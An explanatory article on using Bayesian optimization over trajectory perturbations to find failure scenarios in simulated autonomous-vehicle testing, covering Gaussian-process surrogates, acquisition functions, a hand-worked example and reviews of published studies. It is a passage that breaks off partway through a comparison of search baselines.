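# Bayesian optimization over trajectory perturbations for testing autonomous vehicle stacks

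## What problem does this kind of search solve?

Bayesian optimization over trajectory perturbations is a method for finding traffic situations in which a self-driving vehicle fails. The tester takes an ordinary simulated traffic scene, changes the path or speed of one or more other road users, runs the vehicle's driving software on the altered scene, and records a number that rises as the software does worse. A statistical model of the numbers collected so far then guides the choice of the next change. Simulations take time and dangerous combinations of movements are rare, so testers use this method to try to find one in tens or hundreds of runs rather than millions.

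### The vehicle, the scene and the simulator

The test covers the autonomy stack, the whole driving system from sensor input to planned path. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to make recorded traffic scenes dangerous, describes the usual industrial design as three tasks in sequence. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) into a list of the objects around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. Errors compound from one task to the next. If perception misses a pedestrian behind a parked bus, prediction does not forecast the pedestrian's path and the planner leaves no room. Much of the earlier work gave the planner everyone's true position, so those tests could not expose this kind of failure.

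Not every stack is built this way. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialized modules to fewer, larger models. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Some research systems use a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. The difference matters little for this kind of search, because the tester only needs to run the stack and observe what it does.

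The ego vehicle is the one the stack drives. Any other road user, whether a car, a bus, a cyclist or a pedestrian, is an actor. A scenario is the full description of a test: the road layout, the starting positions, and what the actors do over the next several seconds. Engineers write scenarios at different levels of detail, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four, from least to most detailed: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A logical scenario leaves some quantities open within ranges ("a car cuts in at between 5 and 23 metres per second"), and a concrete scenario fixes every one of them. A search takes the ranges as given and looks within them for a bad concrete scenario.

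*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation-Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulated test into generating the scenario, executing it and evaluating the log. During execution, a simulator such as CARLA or MetaDrive moves the actors a fraction of a second forward, computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would register from its current position, and passes that data to the stack. The stack returns steering, throttle and braking commands, the simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly, and the cycle repeats. This cycle works even if the scene never took place. But if the tester starts from a real recording and moves a bus three metres to the left, the simulator must also erase the bus from the old sensor data, draw it in its new place, and hide whatever is now behind it.

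A query is one pass through generation, execution and evaluation, which takes one candidate scenario and returns one score. The query budget is the number of queries a tester can run, or the computing time available for them.

### Why testers do not simply wait, or try everything

The obvious alternative is to drive on real roads until something goes wrong. The standard estimate of how long that would take comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how many miles a fleet would need to demonstrate its reliability. Their simplest calculation assumes a perfect record. If the chance of getting through any one mile without a failure is R, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. To claim reliability R with confidence C, the fleet therefore needs

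n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a failure. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Putting in that rate and 95% confidence gives 275 million miles without a single fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. For less severe events the arithmetic is kinder, and Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, if the vehicles performed perfectly.

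Waymo has since covered about that distance, which looked out of reach in 2016. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the company was already carrying passengers while it drove those miles, and it describes the resulting crash statistics as retrospective validation and assesses readiness separately. Crashes with a serious injury or worse occurred at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, or roughly one in every hundred million miles, so an engineer who wants to know this week how a new software release handles such a situation has to construct it rather than wait for it to occur.

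*Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek, 2019), one of the early studies of Bayesian optimization for this purpose, makes this argument for simulation. It presents simulation as a complement to road mileage that gives a preliminary assessment. That modest wording is right, because the RAND figures concern proof that failures are rare enough, while a search for failures addresses whether there is a situation within given limits that the stack handles badly, and what that situation looks like.

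Testing in simulation avoids the danger of road testing but can still take a long time. For example, six numbers might describe a car cutting in front of the ego vehicle: the gap at the start, the car's speed, when it begins to change lanes, how long the lane change takes, how hard it brakes afterwards, and the speed of a second car following behind. Trying ten values of each gives one million combinations, which would take about 694 days to simulate on one machine at one minute each.

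A hundred machines would finish in about a week, but two more parameters would multiply the work by a hundred and bring the time back to 694 days. With ten parameters, one machine would need about 19,000 years. Each simulation may also take longer than the assumed minute, since Osikowicz and colleagues put a realistic one at minutes, if not hours. The grid is also coarse. Its ten speeds between 5 and 23 metres per second are 2 metres per second apart, so it could miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow band of speeds. These figures cover only one maneuver on one stretch of road. Wang and colleagues note that the number of scenarios grows exponentially once lane layouts, the number and arrangement of actors, their speeds and their appearance vary too.

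### The problem stated formally

Let x be the trajectory perturbation, written as a vector of d numbers. In the cut-in example d is 6. Each number has a lower and an upper limit, and together the limits define the set of allowed perturbations:

X = { x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, d }

Let f(x) be the score that results when the tester runs the stack on the scene altered by x. The problem is then to find

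x* = arg max f(x) over all x in X

using at most N queries. There is no formula for f. The only way to learn its value at a point is to run the simulation there.

The tester chooses the limits a and b. The search cannot reach the failures that matter if the limits are too tight, but if they are too loose, it will find actors that drive in ways no real person would, and collisions with them may be of little interest. Simple limits are often not enough, so many systems also check, for example, that an actor stays on the road and does not hit other actors.

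The choice of score matters as much. A score of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else would be correct but nearly useless for guiding a search, because almost every query would return 0 and give no hint of where to look next. A graded score avoids this. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, name the distance at closest approach as a common choice for collision avoidance. Turned into something to maximize, the score is minus that distance, so that a comfortable pass at 15 metres scores −15, a near miss at 40 centimetres scores −0.4, and contact scores 0. The second result is still not a failure, but it suggests that the neighbourhood of that perturbation deserves another look. (Much of the literature writes the problem the other way round and minimizes a cost. Reversing the sign makes the two versions identical.)

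In practice, the tester usually needs only an x whose score crosses the failure threshold, not the true maximum. Corso and colleagues call the task of finding such an x falsification. They treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task, which also needs a model of how often each perturbation occurs in traffic.

### Black-box access and what it rules out

A tester has black-box access when they can see the stack's inputs and outputs but not its code, weights or gradients. Corso and colleagues also apply the term "black box" to systems that are too complex to reason about explicitly, such as large neural networks, even when the tester has the code.

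The tester mainly lacks the gradient of f, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. At a given x, the gradient would show whether the cutting-in car should start earlier or brake harder to make the outcome worse, and how much each change matters. Computing it exactly means applying the chain rule backwards through every step from the score to the perturbation, including the planner, the perception network and the simulated sensors. Without access to those steps, the tester can still estimate the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and separately, then comparing scores. Each estimate takes d + 1 queries, or 7 in the cut-in example and 101 with a hundred parameters. f also generally has many peaks, and following even an exact gradient leads only to the nearest one.

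With only black-box access, testers also cannot prove that a system has no failures. Formal verification can in principle do so, but it requires a mathematical model of the system and scales poorly to large systems. A black-box search that finds no failures adds only some confidence that none exist.

Testers accept these losses for several reasons. The code may be proprietary, in which case people outside the company that wrote it usually cannot see it. The simulator may not be differentiable, which *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) gives as the reason black-box methods prevail in the field. A stack made of separately developed modules is hard to differentiate even for its owners, because the hand-offs between modules can involve all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether a faint cluster of lidar points counts as an object. A method that needs only inputs and outputs also works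 on any stack, so a tester can apply the same search to competing systems or successive releases.

Even when the driving stack is closed, part of the gradient can be enough to guide the search. Hanselmann and colleagues described the actors' motion with a simple differentiable model of how a vehicle steers and accelerates. They sent gradients back through that model alone and ignored the path through the driving policy and the sensor rendering. This method had a 20% higher success rate at generating safety-critical scenarios than black-box optimization. It requires a differentiable model of the actors' motion and a score that depends on the actors' positions in a known way. A tester who has both can use gradients instead of black-box search.

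### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

What a query measures depends on whether the stack can replan during the test. In an open-loop test, it plans only once. Wang and colleagues used this method, giving each stack one second of lidar data and getting back a plan for the next five seconds, which they played forward against the actors' movements and scored. In a closed-loop test, the stack receives new sensor data as the scene unfolds and keeps adjusting its plan. Hanselmann and colleagues tested in closed loop, so their ego vehicle could brake or swerve in response to the perturbed actors.

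The open-loop version takes less computation because the simulator does not have to produce new sensor data after every move of the ego vehicle. Its results are harder to interpret, however, because a collision four seconds into a five-second plan may be one that the real vehicle would have avoided by replanning after the first second.

Usage of "closed-loop" varies on whether the surrounding traffic must react to the ego vehicle. Waymo stresses that traffic reacts in closed-loop simulation but not in a replay. In the search problem described here, the perturbed actor commonly follows the path that x prescribes, whatever the ego vehicle does, so a test can be closed-loop for the stack even though that actor never responds to it.

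### Other ways to search without gradients

Bayesian optimization is one of several methods that need only queries and scores. The simplest is uniform random search, which draws each candidate from X with equal probability, regardless of earlier candidates or their scores. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates, combine the highest-scoring ones and add random changes to produce the next generation. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them after each batch. Estimated-gradient methods score small random changes to the current candidate, use the results to estimate which direction increases the score, and move the candidate in that direction.

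Wang and colleagues use the name "random search" for a local search that starts from the original scene and adds or subtracts steps along a fixed set of directions. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well uniform random search would do.

The choice among these methods matters mainly because each query takes a minute. One machine can run only 480 queries in an eight-hour night, fewer than one for every two thousand points of the six-parameter grid. *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) notes that resource-intensive evaluations often rule out the direct use of evolutionary algorithms, such as genetic algorithms and CMA-ES. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) describes the problems Bayesian optimization is meant for in almost the same terms as the testing problem: a function with no known structure and no available derivatives,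 a simple bounded set of inputs, and a limit of typically a few hundred evaluations. With so few evaluations, it can be worth doing extra computation between queries to fit a fast model (usually a Gaussian process) to all the scores so far and use it to decide which simulation to run next.

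## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next simulation?

Bayesian optimization fits a fast model, called a surrogate, to past scores. For every scenario not yet simulated, the surrogate predicts a score and estimates how wrong that prediction might be. A rule called the acquisition function combines the two into one number, and the tester simulates the scenario with the highest number. A scenario can therefore be chosen because it resembles one that went badly or because it is unlike anything tried so far.

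### The loop

1. Choose some initial scenarios without a model and simulate them.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Find the scenario in X with the highest acquisition value.
4. Simulate that scenario and record its score.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.
6. Stop when the query budget runs out or the search has found what the tester wanted, and report the highest-scoring scenario.

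The initial scenarios should cover each parameter's range evenly. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used Latin hypercube sampling for this step when they searched for failures of a highway motion planner in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*. With 15 samples, the method divides each parameter's range into 15 equal slices and places one sample in each. Their rule of thumb is two to five initial samples per parameter. They used five, which meant 15 runs for three parameters and 30 for six.

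Step 3 is also an optimization problem, but an easy one, because evaluating the surrogate takes a tiny fraction of the time a simulation does. Osikowicz and colleagues describe the common shortcut of drawing many random candidates, computing the acquisition value of each and keeping the best. Frazier prefers to maximize the acquisition function using its gradients, which are available even though the gradient of f is not, because the surrogate is an explicit formula.

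If one failure is enough, the search can stop as soon as it finds one. Awasthi and colleagues stopped once the search had found every type of failure in their test, but they knew the types only because they had already simulated a complete grid. Without such a grid, the search usually stops when the simulation budget runs out. Frazier notes that a search may return either the best point it evaluated or the point with the highest predicted value. Safety testing needs the evaluated point, because a predicted collision is not evidence about the stack until it has been simulated.

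### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A GP is defined by its prior mean m, which is the expected score before any simulation, and its kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the scores of scenarios x and x′. A large covariance means that a high score at x is good evidence for a high score at x′.

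Suppose the tester has run n queries and collected the scores y = (y₁, …, yₙ). Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of simulated scenarios, and let k(x) be the list of kernel values between a new scenario x and each simulated one. Let τ² be the noise variance, I the identity matrix and **1** a list of n ones. Conditioning the normal distribution on the observed scores gives a normal distribution for the score at x, with mean and variance

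μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m**1**)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, where each weight depends on how closely that score's scenario is related to x. The variance starts at its prior value, k(x, x), and falls by the amount that the queries have revealed about x. The scores y do not appear in the variance formula, so with the settings fixed, the model's uncertainty depends only on which scenarios the tester has simulated.

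The noise term τ² allows for the same scenario to score differently from run to run, which happens even in simulators meant to be repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 9,729 scenarios twice in MetaDrive and got a different result for 1.52% of them. The standard model assumes that the noise is normally distributed and has the same variance for every scenario.

### Kernels and the length scale

The kernel expresses how quickly scores may change as the scenario changes. Both common kernels depend on a scaled distance r between two scenarios,

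r² = Σᵢ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / ℓᵢ)²

where ℓᵢ is the length scale of parameter i. The squared exponential kernel, with prior variance v, is

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−r²/2)

The correlation between two scenarios' scores is 0.61 when the scenarios are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, where one score is little help in predicting the other. Parameters with short length scales need close sampling, while those with long ones barely affect the score.

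The squared exponential kernel assumes an extremely smooth function, with derivatives of every order. The Matérn family has an extra parameter ν that sets the smoothness, and a popular member, with ν = 5/2, is

k(x, x′) = v · (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5 r)

*Benchmarking five global optimization approaches for nano-optical shape optimization and parameter reconstruction* (2018) links this kernel to efficient convergence when the true function is twice differentiable, a weaker requirement.

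Testers rarely know the length scales in advance. They usually choose the values that make the observed scores most probable, by maximizing (for a prior mean of zero)

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + τ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is larger for settings that fit the scores well, and the determinant in the next term penalizes settings flexible enough to fit almost any scores. With few queries, the estimated settings can be very wrong. Frazier suggests adding a prior distribution over the settings when the fit produces functions that vary implausibly fast or slowly.

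### Acquisition functions

The simplest way to use the surrogate would be to simulate the scenario with the highest predicted score. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, found this "too greedy too soon": the search tends to settle on a minor peak. Always simulating the most uncertain scenario has the opposite fault, as it spends queries on mapping the whole function, including the parts where the stack drives well. Their rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds the two quantities:

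UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The multiplier κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Srinivas and colleagues increased κ slowly with the number of queries, which allowed them to prove limits on how far the search falls short of the best score. Many practical systems keep κ fixed, and Osikowicz and colleagues set it to 1.

Expected improvement needs no multiplier. Let f* be the highest score so far. A new query improves on it by f(x) − f* if that is positive and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement under the GP's prediction is

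EI(x) = (μ(x) − f*) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. This formula is for scores without noise. A close relative, probability of improvement, considers only the chance of beating f* and ignores by how much, so it tends to stay near the best known point. Awasthi and colleagues also used Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the GP and simulates the scenario where that function peaks.

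### An example worked by hand

Suppose a single parameter x is the number of seconds, from 0 to 2, that another driver waits before cutting in front of the ego vehicle. The tester has run two simulations, which scored 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 1, with higher scores being worse for the stack. The surrogate has prior mean 0, prior variance 1, no noise, and a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.5, so the kernel is exp(−2(x − x′)²).

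The two simulated scenarios are two length scales apart, so their covariance is exp(−2) = 0.135. Solving the two equations in K⁻¹y gives a weight of 0.093 for the first scenario and 0.787 for the second. The candidate x = 1.25 has a covariance of 0.044 with x = 0 and 0.882 with x = 1. Its predicted score is

0.044 × 0.093 + 0.882 × 0.787 = 0.70

and its variance is 1 − 0.785 = 0.215, a standard deviation of 0.46. The candidate x = 2 is two length scales from the nearest simulation. Its covariances are 0.0003 and 0.135, so its prediction is 0.11, close to the prior mean. Its variance is 1 − 0.019 = 0.981, a standard deviation of 0.99, which means that the two simulations have revealed almost nothing about it.

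| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | UCB, multiplier 3 | UCB, multiplier 0.5 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 2.09 | 0.93 | 0.139 |
| x = 2 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 0.142 |

Between these two candidates, UCB picks x = 2 when the multiplier is 3 and x = 1.25 when it is 0.5, with the switch at about 1.1. Expected improvement rates the two almost equally. The pattern is the same if the search can choose any point from 0 to 2. With a multiplier of 3, UCB picks a point near 1.83, far from both simulations, and with 0.5 it picks one near 0.74, beside the worst scenario so far.

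The multiplier determines whether the next simulation explores the area around a known near miss or an untested part of the range. A low multiplier suits an engineer who has a promising lead and needs one reproducible failure quickly, but the search may never move beyond that lead. With a multiplier of 0.5, the value at x = 2 is 0.60, which is below the 0.8 already observed at x = 1. The search would skip x = 2, and miss any collision there, unless later results raised the prediction at that point or changed the fitted settings. A high multiplier reduces this risk but leads to more simulations in which the stack drives safely.

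If the engineer simulates x = 2, the refitted model also changes at nearby points. At x = 1.75, the standard deviation falls from 0.94 to 0.42 whatever the score is. The score determines only whether the prediction there goes up or down.

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) also describes a search over one parameter, run in CARLA. The parameter was how far away the car was, in seconds of travel, when a simulated pedestrian appeared at a zebra crossing, and it ranged from 6 to 18 seconds. The search looked for the smallest time gap between the pedestrian and the car passing the same spot. It ran separately for each of 100 simulated pedestrians, with 60 iterations and 15 random initial samples. The pedestrian model was partly random, so identical settings gave different gaps, and the noise term was needed to account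 for this variation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a plain grid would also have been feasible with one parameter, and chose Bayesian optimization partly because it would still be usable with more.

### What the method assumes

The predictions are reliable only if nearby scenarios get similar scores, with "nearby" measured in length scales, and the stated uncertainty is roughly right. In the worked example, reducing the length scale from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing the data would lower the prediction at x = 1.25 from 0.70 to 0.04 and raise its standard deviation to almost 1. The near miss at x = 1 would no longer make the scenarios around it look promising.

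*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists common ways the model can be wrong. The true function may be rougher or smoother than the kernel implies, and the noise may vary across the search space. *ORTHOBO* (2026), which studies Bayesian optimization for tuning machine-learning models, adds that a wrong kernel can bias both the prediction and the uncertainty. UCB stops exploring too early if the uncertainty is too small and explores too much if it is too large.

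### When the score jumps

Driving scores break the smoothness assumption more often than most, because a small change in another driver's timing can turn a near miss into a collision. If the score is minus the closest distance, contact alone causes no jump, since the distance shrinks steadily to zero, but the score may change abruptly if the planner switches from braking to overtaking at some threshold. A score can also be undefined in some scenarios. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (2022) uses a mathematical model of a car joining a main road, where the score is the distance along the road to an approaching vehicle and is undefined whenever the car decides not to pull out.

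Some scores contain a jump by design. *Learning Critical Scenarios in Feedback Control Systems for Automated Driving* (Zhu, Bemporad and colleagues, 2022) minimizes a cost built from the distances between the ego vehicle and the others. If there is no collision, the cost adds up those distances over every time step of a 30-second run. If there is one, the cost uses only the smallest distance during the collision, plus constants for any vehicles not involved. The cost therefore drops steeply at first contact, which ensures that collisions rank above near misses.

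A jump in the score can make a GP's predictions badly wrong. Suppose that, with the settings of the worked example, x = 1.0 gives a near miss with score 0, x = 1.1 gives a collision with score 1, and no score can exceed 1. The GP must pass through both points, so it fits a steep slope between them and continues it past x = 1.1. At x = 1.5 it predicts a score of 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the true score is more than five standard deviations below the prediction. The jump does not increase the standard deviation, because the variance formula does not contain the scores.

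Adding noise removes the overshoot but blurs the boundary. With a noise variance of 0.09, the GP predicts 0.39 at the near miss and 0.57 at the collision, so two very different outcomes get similar predictions. A shorter length scale would let the curve rise more sharply, but it would apply everywhere, so the GP would also make less use of distant simulations in regions where the score changes slowly and they were useful. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) identifies this as the basic conflict, since a single length scale has to fit both the smooth regions and the jump.

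Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, fitted an ordinary GP to 100 samples of a sine wave that jumps up by 10 in one part of its range. The fit smoothed over the jumps, treated the sine wave as noise and overstated the variance across the whole range. Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, warn that such errors carry over into locating failure regions and choosing the next run, the two tasks for which a tester wants the surrogate.

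The search can still succeed when the score has a jump. A tester who needs only one failure can tolerate a blurred boundary as long as the predicted score still rises towards the collisions. A pass/fail score has no such rise, so when Awasthi and colleagues fitted their surrogate to one, the search could only explore until the first failure appeared.

Several methods avoid fitting one smooth surface across a break. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, handle requirements with several parts, such as "stay two metres from the bus and stay in the lane". The safety margin for the whole requirement is the smaller of the two margins, so it has a kink wherever the two cross. They fit a separate GP to each margin, compute a pessimistic bound for each, and then take the minimum. This handles kinks that come from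 combining smooth measurements, but not a jump within one of them. For jumps, Flowers and colleagues sort the scores into a high and a low group, then give the GP each scenario's estimated probability of being in the high group as an extra input. Their benchmarks include a manufacturing simulation but no driving tests.

### Other surrogates used in driving tests

Any model can replace the GP if it supplies a prediction and some basis for exploration. One option is a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts scenarios into groups with yes/no questions ("does the car cut in before 0.5 seconds?") and predicts one score for each group. Osikowicz and colleagues used 100 trees, taking the mean of their outputs as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They chose the forest over a GP after it predicted scores far better on their scenarios, which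 took 461 numbers to describe and included categories such as the type of road.

Trees model jumps well because a threshold can fall exactly at the boundary, but they estimate uncertainty poorly far from the data. In the hand-worked example, a large forest that trains each tree on a random resample of the two results would predict about 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.26 at both x = 1.25 and x = 2. Both candidates lie beyond the only threshold that the trees can learn, so UCB scores them equally at any multiplier and does not favor the unexplored one.

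Zhu and colleagues used radial basis functions instead. The method, GLIS, comes from Bemporad (2019), in *Global optimization via inverse distance weighting and radial basis functions*. Its surrogate is a weighted sum of bumps or bowls, one centred on each simulated scenario:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ φ(ε dᵢ(x))

Here dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to simulated scenario i, φ is now the chosen shape rather than the normal density, and ε sets its width. The weights βᵢ make the surface pass through every observed score. With a Gaussian shape, this is the same formula as the mean of a noise-free GP with prior mean zero. The difference lies in the exploration term, which comes from geometry and not from a probability model:

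z(x) = (2/π) arctan(1 / Σᵢ dᵢ(x)⁻²)

This term is zero at every simulated scenario and grows with distance from all of them. In the hand-worked example it is 0.04 at x = 1.25 and 0.43 at x = 2, so it separates candidates that the forest cannot. It takes little computation, but it does not estimate the likely error. The acquisition function also includes a term for how much nearby scores differ from the surrogate's predictions, and adjustable weights balance both terms against the prediction.

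Zhu and colleagues tested a lane-keeping and obstacle-avoidance controller against one, three and five other vehicles, with 2, 6 and 10 parameters for their starting positions and speeds. Averaged over 20 repetitions, GLIS found 4 collisions in 50 simulations of the smallest test, and 30 and 32 in 100 simulations of the larger ones. Latin hypercube sampling alone found 0, 2 and 4. A method can raise its count by continuing to sample around a failure it has already found. In one run of the six-parameter test, all 64 collisions involved the same other vehicle.

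Tree-structured Parzen estimators reverse the usual question. A GP estimates the score of a given scenario, whereas this method estimates where high-scoring scenarios tend to lie. As Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, explains, the algorithm splits past queries into a small group with the best results, for instance the top 15%, and a large group with the rest. For a tester, "best" means worst for the stack. It then estimates how densely each group fills the space, by placing a small bell curve on every member and adding a flat background, and picks the candidate with the highest ratio

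p(x | best group) / p(x | rest)

The method gives no error bar. It explores because of the flat background density, which counts as one extra member in each group. After 100 queries split 15 to 85, the ratio is (1/16) / (1/86), or about 5.4, in an unvisited region and much lower near a cluster of harmless scenarios. An unvisited region can therefore score higher than one known to be safe. But the algorithm draws its candidates from the best group's density, so few of them land far from earlier successes. Watanabe notes that the rule is equivalent to probability of improvement and tends to keep the search local.

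*Automatic Generation Method of Autonomous Driving Simulation Test Scenarios* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayesian optimization to weather settings in CARLA and reported a 3.11-fold increase in critical scenarios over random search. The test did not vary the movements of other road users, whose timing can determine whether a collision occurs, even when it changes only slightly.

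## How well does it work when a few numbers describe the other road users?

In tests that described a scenario with one to six numbers, Bayesian optimization usually found dangerous situations within tens or a few hundred simulations. It is less clear whether random sampling would have taken longer, because most of these studies compared their search with a complete grid, which is easy to beat, or with nothing.

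### Early searches

*Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, the 2019 study by Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek, tested a camera-based driving system in the CARLA simulator. Wang and colleagues compare earlier methods in *AdvSim*. They list two scenarios and two actors for this study, and describe the actors as following high-level routes on a graph. The search was also meant to produce training material. According to *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios for the Development*, by Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues, it scored scenarios by straight-line distance, and the driving system then learned from them to avoid pedestrians. Schütt and colleagues object that scenarios produced this way are unsuitable as a test set, because the search always works against the current state of a system that keeps changing. This objection matters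 much more for comparing two releases on equal terms than for improving one.

Someone has to decide which numbers to vary. In the same year, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues, in *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, took them from a hazard analysis called STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps which component controls which, and then goes through each control command asking how it could do harm: by its absence, by its presence, by bad timing or by lasting too long or too short. For a low-speed automated vehicle, one harmful command was to brake too gently after detecting a pedestrian. The pass criterion was that the two do not collide, and the circumstances of the command supplied four parameters:

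- the vehicle's speed, from 40 to 60 km/h
- the pedestrian's speed, from 5 to 20 km/h
- the angle at which the pedestrian crosses, from 0 to 10 degrees
- the vehicle's deceleration once it brakes, from 3 to 6 m/s²

In CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator, the pedestrian emerged from behind other cars. The score, with its sign reversed so that higher is worse, was 0 at the edge of a five-metre safety zone and 5 at a collision. The search used expected improvement and found a collision in which the vehicle was travelling at 58 km/h and the pedestrian at 17.8 km/h, with an angle of 4.6 degrees and a deceleration of 3 m/s². A plot of the search at that deceleration covers only 22 simulations.

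Gangopadhyay and colleagues list five failures, and in all of them the pedestrian is running, at 11.6 km/h or more. Two of the four parameters describe the vehicle rather than the pedestrian, and in three of the failures the vehicle's deceleration is at the lowest value allowed. The search was therefore selecting a poorly braking vehicle as well as a difficult pedestrian. This is useful for setting a braking requirement but less informative about a vehicle whose braking performance is already set.

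They saw no failures above 5 m/s² and concluded that braking harder than that would be a safe strategy. A search cannot support a conclusion that strong, and the radar's 15-metre range is a reason to doubt it. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h that first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and brakes at 6 m/s² would still be moving at about 36 km/h when it reached the pedestrian's position. If it missed, the pedestrian was not in its path at that moment, and a slightly different walking speed or angle might have led to a collision.

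An extension of the method looked for more than one failure. After finding a collision, the algorithm searched for the edges of the dangerous region around it, excluded that region and searched the rest. The score is zero at an edge, so the algorithm squared it to make zero the lowest possible value, which an ordinary search for a minimum can find. Around the collision at 58 km/h, the edges were at pedestrian speeds of 15.7 and 19.8 km/h. An engineer learns more from this range than from a single point, but each edge requires a separate search.

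Gangopadhyay and colleagues included no baseline. They counted nine billion possible test cases by varying three of the parameters in steps of a hundredth of a unit, but no tester would need steps of 0.01 km/h to hit a band about 4 km/h wide.

Schütt and colleagues' 2022 comparison has the same weakness. They simulated an ego vehicle turning at an urban intersection, with a pedestrian, a truck and a second car nearby. The driving software combined simulated camera, lidar and radar data, tracked the objects it found and planned a path. The search varied how long the pedestrian waited before crossing (50 values), where the ego vehicle started (250 values) and the second car's top speed (50 values). Simulating all 625,000 combinations would take 217 days at 30 seconds each, while the search used about 430 simulations, or under four hours. It found near-collisions, including cases where the ego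 vehicle reached the intersection just behind the truck and could not see the pedestrian.

Nobody ran the grid, and one that fine would be unnecessary. The same 430 simulations would cover a grid with seven or eight values per parameter, but the study does not show whether such a grid would also have found the near-collisions.

Its more useful finding was that the second car's speed hardly mattered. When the ego vehicle turned right, the two cars' paths never crossed, and in both versions the second car may have started too close to the intersection to gain much speed. A grid search wastes simulations on an irrelevant parameter, because it repeats every combination of the other parameters for each value of that one. With sequential search or random sampling, each new simulation can try new values of the parameters that matter.

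Schütt and colleagues also showed why varying one parameter at a time can be misleading. With the other two parameters fixed, the pedestrian's delay did not affect the danger when the ego vehicle turned left. When all three varied, a cluster of dangerous scenarios appeared at a delay of about 2 seconds, with the ego vehicle starting from other positions. They repeated the search with five scores, some based on distance and some on time, and all five gave similar clusters.

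### Against evenly spread samples

Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a sampling baseline in *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*. They searched over the point on the road that another car tries to reach, and left the rest of its motion to ProSim, a neural network trained to imitate recorded traffic. ProSim first encodes the map and every road user's starting state. It combines these with the goal to set up a driving policy for each car, and each policy then chooses its car's next movements based on the current positions of all the cars. For the ego vehicle, Mondelli and colleagues replaced ProSim's movements with those of the planner they were testing. The test was closed-loop in both directions because the planner and the other car could respond to each other.

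The planner used model predictive control, repeatedly solving an optimization problem to choose its next actions. Its objective was to reach the goal as fast as possible without a collision, and it predicted that other cars would stay in the centre of their lane at constant speed. It received the true positions of all road users, so the test did not cover perception.

Mondelli and colleagues tested an ego vehicle that had to move into the right lane of a highway. The other car started in front of it, in front and to the right, or behind. The score was the negative of the smallest distance between the two cars. They used a GP with a Matérn kernel and UCB, with no initial samples, and ran 75 episodes for each starting layout. They compared these with 75 episodes whose goals came from Sobol sampling, which spreads points more evenly than independent random draws.

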